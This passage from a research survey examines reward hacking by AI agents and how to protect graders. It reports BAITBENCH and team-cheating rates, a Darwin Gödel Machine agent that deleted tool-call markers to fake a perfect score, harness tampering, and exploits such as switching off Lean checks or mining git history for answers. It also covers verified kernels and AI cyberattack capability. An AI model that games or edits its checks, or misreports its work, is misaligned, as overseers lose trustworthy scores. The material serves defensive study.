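| Agent | All runs | Without the validity rule | With the validity rule |
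|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate partly reflects inactivity, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the others, its rate was 46.8%.

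By the narrow definition, this is reward gaming, not tampering, because the unaltered evaluator ran on the agents' real predictions and produced the score that counted. It is less clear that this was always cheating. The basic instructions asked for the lowest possible error and banned direct use of the test labels, but did not ban learning about entities from the training data. A statistician who expected future data from the same entities would routinely do that. The validity rule does ban it, and the overall rate under that rule was still 54.0%, which is better evidence that agents ignored what their users wanted.

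### Cheating that spreads between agents

The studies so far tested agents alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put agents in teams that could see one another's submissions. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to satisfy particular ones, and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Agents had a tool for writing files, and Vaid counted editing the tests as cheating. But an agent could also cheat without editing them, by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

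Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Teams shared a record that labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still copied the behaviour.

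Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to this effect, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect was also sometimes temporary. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater influenced many others on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

In these teams, the grader's label determined which work passed, but other agents also used it to judge what the system would tolerate and often cited it in their written reasoning. They could also see a working method in the record, which may be why many agents copied rejected cheats. One grading mistake can therefore lead to more, even though the grader's code never changes. Vaid suggests withholding the "accepted" label until a submission has passed hidden tests.

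### What the rates measure

None of these percentages estimates how often models cheat in everyday use. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task, and Vaid's agents could not pass all the tests honestly, so these experiments measure willingness to cheat under temptation. Thaman's environment imitates common testing practice, but its tasks were meant to elicit cheating. METR's 0.7% comes from tasks that METR had tried to make robust against cheating, so it may be closer to an ordinary rate, at least for one model in 2025. Rogero also cites Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions, which classed nearly 2% of them as severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight, a broader category than tampering with a score.

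The studies differ too much for their results to show which models cheat more. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates of reward hacking in Thaman's benchmark and in Vaid's comparison, but the highest in BAITBENCH. The studies tested different model versions and defined cheating differently. In these papers, "reward hacking" includes both copying a forbidden answer file and averaging an entity's past values, and a model could easily do one and refuse the other.

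Most of the judges were also language models. BAITBENCH used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both among the agents tested. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from another family gave a similar overall rate. The researchers found no significant sign that either judge favoured its own family. Both judges could still be wrong about the same run. On 25 usable cases that people had also labelled, each judge matched the human label 19 times, although the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases. Vaid combined an automatic detector with language models that were not told which condition they were reading. Thaman used fixed rules, which are easier to audit but can miss an exploit that nobody anticipated. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs.

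A model's measured cheating rate depends partly on the wording of its prompt, and instructions don't always change it in the expected direction. The validity rule lowered BAITBENCH's overall rate by 6.2 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 accounting for most of the drop. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference. In Vaid's study, a sentence explaining how acceptance worked had a much larger effect. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not see the sentence. Both groups were under the same ban on cheating.

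### Which conditions failed

The table sorts the main cases by what the agent could edit and which condition failed:

| Case | Could the agent edit the grader? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, edited reward function | Yes | Scoring code altered |
| METR, evaluator replaced | Yes, while it ran | Scoring code altered |
| METR, rigged comparison | It could replace an operation the grader used | Scoring altered in effect, with its own lines intact |
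| METR, copied answer and false timing | It could interfere with the measurement | Input falsified |
| Africa and Ting, inflated self-grades | No | Input falsified |
| Thaman, tampering | Local checks only | Local scoring altered |
| Thaman, invented results | Local checks only | Input falsified |
| Thaman, copied answers | Local checks only | None (gaming) |
| Prasad and colleagues, shortcuts in the data | No | None (gaming) |
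| Vaid, code written to fit a faulty test | Editing forbidden, and unnecessary | None (gaming) |

In the 2026 measurements, the scoring code usually stayed intact. Thaman counted a run as tampering even if it also fitted other categories, so the 19% share for tampering is unlikely to be an undercount. In BAITBENCH, the evaluator was read-only throughout, and more than half of the results still counted as reward hacking.

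The exceptions are Anthropic's 2024 environment and some of METR's tasks, where the model could reach the scoring code. The small models tested in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) also changed an editable evaluator in about half of their runs. So the pattern partly reflects how researchers built their tests, because models altered scoring code when they could, and many recent tests don't let them.

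In other 2026 incidents that Rogero lists, agents also sought information that would get them a high score from a working grader. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. On an early version of another set of tasks, it tried to obtain the grading rubric in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed a hidden test suite.

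These experiments include few cases of agents skipping the scoring step or overriding its output. Thaman's categories include attempts to crash or stall the grader, but the benchmark gives no credit when the grader fails. In most of these tests, the researchers started the grader and recorded its result themselves, and the agent needed a score from it to succeed. An agent whose own code calls the objective component, as in the planning loop, would not face that restriction, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often it would skip the call.

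## Self-modifying agents and locked graders

In a few research systems, an agent rewrites its own program while separate code scores its work. These systems are closer to the planning loop than ordinary coding tests, because the agent can edit some of the code between its work and the grader. The idea dates back at least to 2003, when Schmidhuber proposed the self-rewriting Gödel machine.

### Proof before any change

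A Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it rewrites that code once it has proved that the change increases expected utility.

In principle, this protects the call path as well as the utility function. A realistic agent refuses to delete the call or corrupt its predictor because its successor would do worse by its current utility function. For the same reason, the machine would not normally find a sound proof in favor of such a rewrite. However, its proofs are about a formal description of itself and its surroundings, and if that description is wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful change.

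Requiring proof that a change will help before an agent makes it is also impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. The tool may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different set-up, and nobody can prove in advance that even this seemingly useful addition will help.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers gates, which are programs V(p, q) that always decide whether to replace program p with candidate q. It proves that if candidates can depend on the gate's decision, every gate is wrong about some candidate. Such a candidate computes V's decision about it, then performs better than p if V rejects it and worse if V accepts it. A gate that requires a sound proof can err only by rejecting a good candidate, whereas a gate that relies on tests can also accept a bad one. Guarantees are possible again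 if the gate runs a limited evaluation on a limited number of candidates, but they cover only performance on that evaluation, not improvement in general.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with a test. It starts from one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and gives it one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It analyses the agent's past test results to suggest a new feature, and the agent edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

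Zhang, Hu and colleagues let the agents edit their own Python code, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents. They ran everything in isolated sandboxes with time limits. However, the paper's ethics statement also lists "evaluation harnesses" within the scope of self-improvement.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development, so it had learned more than how to exploit the SWE-bench grader.

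### The missing markers

The clearest failure came from a separate experiment. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Sakana AI, a company involved in the research, adds in its account *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read logs containing these made-up results and mistakenly concluded that its code had passed.

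Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the DGM to fix this. The agent's program put special markers in its log whenever it really called a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so a detector searched the model's plain text for them. The maximum score of 2 required real tool use in every call to the model and no detected imitation.

The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, but the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers because it was part of their own program. One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it did so by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and had not solved the problem.

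The detector was unaltered, it ran, and its score counted. It reported no imitation because the program no longer produced the evidence the detector searched for. Of the four conditions for a score to matter, only the requirement for true input was not met, as in the U and Q case.

The motive for this edit is hard to judge. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a "structured format", which could be a cover story or an honest description of misguided tidying. In either case, the DGM's selection rule makes an agent with a high score more likely to become a parent.

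Sakana AI says the researchers noticed the problem because the DGM keeps a traceable record of every change. They saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the detector's code, so hiding it had helped somewhat. A sturdier design would record real tool calls outside the agent's program, so the agent could not erase the evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. That part would need its own source of evidence, or another agent could defeat it in the same way.

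### When the improvement procedure is editable too

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding agents but not for agents with other tasks, such as reviewing scientific papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself.

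Hyperagents improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing reward functions for simulated robots. Some also developed better ways to improve themselves, such as keeping a memory and tracking their performance, and these methods helped when the researchers applied them to grading mathematical solutions. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the language model, the evaluation or the rule for picking parents, though a preliminary experiment explored changes to that rule. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation as well. Such a system would then have no fixed standard for judging whether a change to the evaluation was an improvement.

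Even when the evaluation is fixed, an agent can corrupt the code around it. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such tampering in published runs of five self-improving systems. A harness is the code around a language model that runs its tools, manages its memory and handles its results. In one example from the paper, a code change is mostly harmless, but two of its lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. An AI auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, flagged 63.1% of iterations in the DGM's runs and 73.6% in those of Hyperagents. Tampering often persisted in the lineage of the best agent, because descendants inherit the edited code.

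These percentages do not measure how often agents cheated, because the definition of tampering is broad and the auditor makes mistakes. Tampering includes mislabelled sources and missing records as well as false scores, whatever the agent intended and whether or not the score went up. Wang, Zhang and Shao tested the auditor on edits that another model had planted in recorded changes, and it found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, if errors were independent, the auditor would wrongly flag an iteration with ten harmless edits about 48% of the time (1 − 0.937^10).

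### A proof checker as the grader

Lean is a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own methods for finding such proofs. Only a small trusted runtime, which the agents cannot change, decides whether a theorem counts as proved. The system tests the agents' changes to themselves by running the new agents, as the DGM does, rather than by proving that the changes are improvements, as a Gödel machine would.

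| | DGM | Hyperagents | Lean agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Partly editable | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for picking parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
| Test tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Change under fixed rules |
| Scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The runtime ignores an agent's own reports of success. It combines the agent's proof with the original theorem statement and has Lean check the result. It rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholders for missing steps, and any that contains top-level commands, which could substitute a different theorem. If an agent marks an intermediate result as solved, the runtime checks that too. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change to its own files. The runtime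 starts the check, supplies the theorem and records the verdict, so it controls nearly the whole call path.

Over 15 generations, the solve rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1% in a run where the practice problems became harder as the agents improved. In a second run with unchanging practice problems, the best agent reached 32.0%. This is weak evidence that making the practice problems harder helps, because there was only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the first run and only two from the second, so the first was more likely to produce a high top score.

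Proof checking suits a fixed grader because the standard of success is exact and the grader receives the proof itself instead of a description of it. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so the checker can be comparatively simple. If the goal is to establish a theorem, it doesn't matter how the agent found the proof, and even a copied proof is enough. The method does matter in a test of whether an agent can locate a photograph from visual clues, because the agent could pass by copying the location from the metadata.

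However, Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. The checker's settings also need protection. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving task in which an isolated grader rebuilt an agent's submission from scratch and accepted an invalid proof because the submission had switched off part of Lean's checking. The agent couldn't access the grader, but it could use the files it was allowed to submit to change how the grader worked.

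Li and colleagues also recorded how well the agents broke their proofs into smaller verified steps, but the fixed grader did not reward this skill, and it barely improved. The successful agents mostly wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. The protections also had a drawback. One agent tried to add search tools that started other programs, which the runtime forbids, and a descendant without those tools solved only 13.2% of its practice problems.

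Few tasks have such an exact standard of success. Li and colleagues contrast their system with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together because there may be no fixed right answer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an experiment that shows the risk of evolving them together. When researchers removed the fixed reference points from an evaluator that evolved alongside an agent's skills, one measure of report quality gave a pass in almost every case. A separate measure of skill also improved, so the agents had made some real progress, but the passes were no longer a reliable sign of it.

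### One lock for each route

Most machine-learning tasks have an evaluation script instead of a proof checker, and the script is often in the agent's workspace. Atinafu and Cohen studied two ways to cheat in this arrangement. An agent can change the script, or it can train its model on the test data. They ran scripted attacks on tasks involving credit risk, images and the sentiment of sentences, using both routes in every run:

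| Protection | Changing the script worked | Training on test data worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score comes from a clean outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% |
| Training code cannot read test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The table confirms that each protection stops only the attack it was designed to stop. Because the attacks were fixed scripts, it can't be used to estimate how often agents would use either route. The small language models working without a script often changed the evaluation but never read the test data during training, so the clean copy alone was enough for them. A designer who had seen only those runs might have left the test data exposed to an agent that would use it.

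The first protection is only loosely a lock. The agent can still edit the script in its workspace, but the official score no longer depends on that copy. Like an isolated grader, this protection puts part of the call path out of the agent's reach.

With both protections, the median run took about 25–31% longer when the models made edits, but only about 2% longer with a control agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to extra checks and repeated evaluations. Their file-access monitor can miss files that the agent reads through another program.

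Independent scoring has a similar benefit with larger models. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 15 models were allowed to game the scorers in their workspaces, 505 of 677 attempts succeeded, but only 38 of those 505 also passed an independent rerun on held-out data.

A designer can also block one path to protected information and leave another open. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs and found that agents often obtained reference solutions from git history, the stored record of a project's versions. Some of their patches stopped the recorded exploit but left the same solution available elsewhere, so they replayed the old exploit against each patch, ran new agents on the repaired task, and audited any new passes. No attempt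 got past the final patches, but they tested this on only three case studies.

### Following the score through a run

BenchShield is a system for finding such routes and for determining whether an agent used one. It models a test as a sequence of stages: set-up, the agent's work, handoff to the grader, scoring, collection of the score, and release of the results. It records events that could affect the score, such as an agent gaining access to a file, a submission crossing to the grader, or the system reading a result. Zheng and colleagues check these events against seven requirements, most of which correspond to conditions in the planning loop:

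| Requirement | Related condition | Effect of a separate grading environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot see protected answers | None (prevents gaming) | Removes most exposure |
| The agent cannot control the grader's files or state | Scoring unaltered | Removes most exposure |
| Only declared work reaches the grader | Input true | Removes most exposure |
| The score comes from the grader | Output decisive | Removes most exposure |
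| Crashes and skipped checks count as failures | Score called | None |
| Logs and leftover files do not affect later runs | Several | Some |
| A passing result means that the agent did the intended task | None (gaming) | None |

Zheng and colleagues estimated the effects in the last column from 178 task packages with known exploits. For the first four requirements, a separate environment would have removed the exposure in 82–95% of the affected packages. None of the six isolation measures they studied would have helped with failure handling or with the meaning of a passing result. For example, a system that treats a crashed grader as a pass will do so wherever the grader runs.

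A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events, verified that safe configurations of the model avoid forbidden states. This result applies to the model, not to any real sandbox. To apply the result to a real run, BenchShield needs accurate records from the surrounding infrastructure. It also uses language models to interpret those records, although their judgments cannot delete or alter the recorded events.

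BenchShield distinguishes a task that an agent could exploit from a run in which an agent did so. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs:

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no known weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exploitable task | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict. Counting the other 18 as failures gives 84%. Perhaps more importantly, BenchShield did not certify any exploit as a clean run. But the exploits were replays of known attacks, so the test doesn't establish how well the system would detect new ones. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript, without the infrastructure's records, was right 36% of the time.

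### Gains on the wrong tests

Locks and event records mainly address tampering, but a self-improving agent can also raise its score on an intact grader without getting better at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026) measures this in agents that repeatedly optimise code. The agents could use only a public set of evaluations, while the researchers held back a separate set of more realistic tasks.

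On KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics processor code, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving performance on the real tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The proportion grew from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study counts all of this as reward hacking, but a careful programmer who tunes code against one set of examples can also end up with improvements that work only on those examples. Locking the grader doesn't prevent either, because the public score accurately measures performance on those examples but doesn't measure whether the improvements work on others.

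Asking agents to criticise their own changes did not reliably help. It reduced the problem by about 17–19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

Hidden tasks reveal the gap better. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a separate scorer evaluates every saved version on data outside the agent's workspace, but only after the run has ended. This prevents the agent from optimising against the hidden scores, but it also means the scores can't guide its improvement. If designers use hidden scores to choose which agents to keep each round, the search will favour agents that happen to suit the hidden tasks, and the designers will eventually need new tasks.

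## How a more capable attacker affects each guarantee

Hidden tests and Lean's proof checker can both protect a score today. Hidden tests catch a self-improving agent's false gains only while the agent can't find out what is in them, so they would be less reliable against an agent with more skill, more speed or many more attempts. Lean's verdict on a proof doesn't depend on keeping anything from the agent, so it wouldn't weaken in this way.

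Protections for an objective component depend on three things, often in combination. Some depend on secrecy or the effort an attack takes, and hold because nobody has yet guessed a memory address, seen a test or found a bug. Control-flow integrity, type-safe languages and the seL4 operating system kernel depend on proofs that hold under stated assumptions. A grader on another machine depends on separation, which can be physical or administrative (based on who has permission to do what).

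### Effort and secrecy

Address randomisation is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the location of a piece of code has n equally likely values and changes after every wrong guess. The chance that at least one of k guesses is right is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

With n = 65,536, a single guess almost never works, but at least one of 100,000 guesses succeeds about 78% of the time. A designer can offset the attacker's extra speed by making the secret longer. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for any realistic speed-up to matter.

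Skill is harder to counter because a skilled attacker may not have to guess. Hu and colleagues reached a file server's encryption key even though address randomisation hid its location. Hidden tests can also leak, because every score an agent receives gives it some information about them.

Designers can't set how much effort an attacker needs to find an undiscovered bug, and can barely estimate it. Recent evidence suggests this effort has fallen sharply. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them, for $1.2 million. Each flaw could let an ordinary program take full control of the machine, which would defeat a grader protected only by running in a separate process. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280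 per flaw, using a model that OpenAI had not released. That figure is an average over a long run, and the first flaw, which is all an attacker needs, might cost more or less.

Other counts of software flaws have also risen. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox, compared with 22 in earlier testing with Claude Opus. Nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), describes a chart by the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman showing that Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued flaws each, and release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500.

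The Linux figures count repairs, so they don't show that the kernel is getting worse. Defenders can run the same searches, and attackers can't use a fixed flaw against a patched machine. If maintainers remove flaws faster than programmers add them, the next flaw should eventually become hard to find, though nobody knows how far Linux is from that point.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen real attacks take less effort. Its assessment of 24 November 2026, reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses were new, but the attackers' tools searched more quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent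 nearly everything it had seen. However, David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet mature.

### A proof about every input

More attempts don't help an attacker against a sound proof. A theorem about a kernel typically has the form "if assumptions A hold, then property G holds for every sequence of requests that programs can make". That includes every sequence an attacker could try, even if they try a billion or find one that no person would think of. The attacker can break G only when A is false. Similarly, the CFI theorem already assumes the attacker can rewrite all of data memory at every step.

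The best-known example for a whole kernel is seL4. It is a microkernel, which means that only a minimum of code runs in the processor's privileged mode, and file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes three layers of proof:

1. The kernel's C code implements a formal specification of what the kernel should do.
2. The specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means, for example, that a program can't change data without the authority to do so.
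3. The machine code behaves as the proof about the C code assumes, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

Together, these results rule out buffer overflows and return-oriented programming inside the kernel. They also mean that if a grader and an agent run as separate programs on seL4, and the agent holds no capability for the grader's memory, no sequence of requests to the kernel will let the agent write to that memory.

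The first layer covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding reusable frameworks. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20 person-years, including the frameworks. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, but they still cover only single-core configurations, and some properties are proved only for some processors.

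seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the theorem takes for granted. Some of these assumptions may have been false from the start, and others could become false later:

| Assumption | How it could already be false | How it could become false |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (for Arm processors) are correct | An unnoticed error | Someone replaces the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | An unnoticed error | Someone replaces the kernel |
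| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A design flaw | Physical interference |
| Devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel | A faulty driver | An attacker takes over a driver |

The security proofs also require the system to start with the right permissions. Boyton notes in *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel* that most systems rely on hand-written, ad hoc code to set them.

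A more capable attacker is better at finding assumptions that were already false, just as it is better at finding ordinary bugs. It still can't find an error in 340 lines of assembly code if there isn't one. To make a true assumption false, the attacker needs access to something outside the proof, such as the hardware, a driver or an administrator, and greater skill may help it get that access.

Heiser recounts that hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference failed to compromise a drone running seL4. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the proof because, as Anderson argued, a failed attack leaves a system's strength unknown. The uncertainty is greater for attackers who did not exist in 2021.

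### Cheaper proofs and safer languages

For years, systems like seL4 were rare because the proofs took so much work. AI agents have now greatly reduced the work needed for some of these proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help verify xv6, a small Unix-style teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework.

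The theorem covers some of what the seL4 proofs assume. It applies to the finished machine code, including the start-up code and assembly, on a processor with several cores. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few specified error messages. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any output will appear, or that secrets can't leak from one program to another. The seL4 proofs do cover secrecy, within the limits of their model.

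The two efforts therefore aren't directly comparable. The original seL4 proof had about 24 lines of proof for each line of C. The xv6 development has about 240 for each line of the kernel, or 1.6 million in total, though it also covers several user programs and reasons in finer detail about the hardware. A program called Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read all of it, but people still had to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper.

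In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code one lemma at a time from Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs, and allowed up to thirty attempts at each. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules without expert help. Earlier automated systems had proved roughly 12–48% of the theorems they attempted, usually on easier material. The lemmas already existed, so the agent had to find proofs but not decide what was worth proving.

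Repeated attempts are harmless against a sound proof checker because it rejects every incorrect proof. With an imperfect test suite, an agent that keeps submitting faulty programs will probably get one through eventually. The software around the proof checker still has to keep the agent from changing what has to be proved. Kan and colleagues rejected attempts that dropped or altered a target lemma, used a placeholder for a missing proof, or assumed the result as an axiom.

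Smaller systems do less well, but they are improving on seL4 itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run locally, and it proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The previous best result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a language model combined with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. These rates count theorems proved separately, and a kernel proof missing a quarter of its theorems would not give the guarantee.

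Type-safe languages offer a more limited guarantee for much less work. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects programs that could cause common memory errors, so programmers don't have to write proofs.

Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler can't check. Rust's standard library uses such code internally, so the safety of ordinary programs depends on it. Kan and colleagues' agent also proved all 217 lemmas in an existing safety proof for parts of that library. The strength of the guarantee for a particular program depends on how much of its own code is unsafe. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the program's logic, so a type-safe scoring function could still add rocks when it should subtract them.

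### Physical and administrative separation

A smarter agent still can't send messages to a machine that has no connection to the one it runs on. But a useful grader has to receive work, and somebody has to administer it, so in practice the separation almost always has openings. The safety of those openings depends partly on people configuring them correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research parts, and did not plant an attack route through it. Models had to gain control of the research part without any credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra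 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, states that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The result has important caveats. Zorz reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. The network was also small and unlike those of most organisations. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which makes the result weaker evidence about well-configured networks. The misconfiguration is also a good example of how administrative separation fails. A security company had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review its design, yet one of its internal boundaries was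 not where they thought it was.

Speed matters here, unlike for a proof, because administrators often rely on noticing an intrusion and stopping it. An attack that starts on Friday evening and takes 15 hours is over before most of them are back at work. The greater number of attempts can help administrators, since the NCSC found current AI attack tools noisy and easy to detect, but it warned that future tools might be stealthier.

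Several of the enclave attacks required someone to install a device in the server. A more persuasive agent might convince someone to give it that kind of physical access or change a permission, which no amount of computing would achieve. Requiring approval from two people makes this harder, but only if the same story wouldn't persuade both.

### What a theorem leaves out

A proof establishes "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to *The Proof* by Trustworthy Systems, the group that produced the original seL4 proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes the same problem in security software that AI agents wrote and verified, with 49,280 separate proof obligations. The proofs were sound, but some defects survived because nobody had specified the relevant property. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a routine for deriving keys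 contained a transposition that passed every obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

The formal model of the machine can also be wrong or incomplete. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal description of RISC-V processors, on which their theorem depends. The omission of time from the model is harder to fix. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that even when a kernel protects memory perfectly, one program's use of memory changes how quickly another program's requests complete. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover these timing channels, though researchers are working on them. If a grader holds hidden answers, an agent on the same machine might learn something about them from timing, without reading the grader's memory.

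The theorem does not cover false input. A fully verified utility function running on seL4 would still accept the false description of plan C. The xv6 theorem has a similar, explicit limit. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox and the kernel remains safe, but the program can print anything on the console. A grader that relied on that console would have unreliable evidence, even though the kernel is verified.

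The theorem also doesn't cover how people configure the system. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not by itself isolate the parts of a system. The designers must also choose a verified configuration and set up the permissions correctly. If an administrator grants the agent access to the grader's memory, the kernel will enforce that permission as reliably as any other.

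Defenders of verification can reply that a smaller trusted part leaves fewer of these gaps. The idea is older than the reference monitor. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace it to a 1967 talk by Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency, who wanted to limit unrestricted access to memory to "a few well-tested units" of code. A simple inequality supports this. If G can fail only when one of the assumptions A_1, …, A_n is false, then

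P(G fails) ≤ P(A_1 is false) + … + P(A_n is false).

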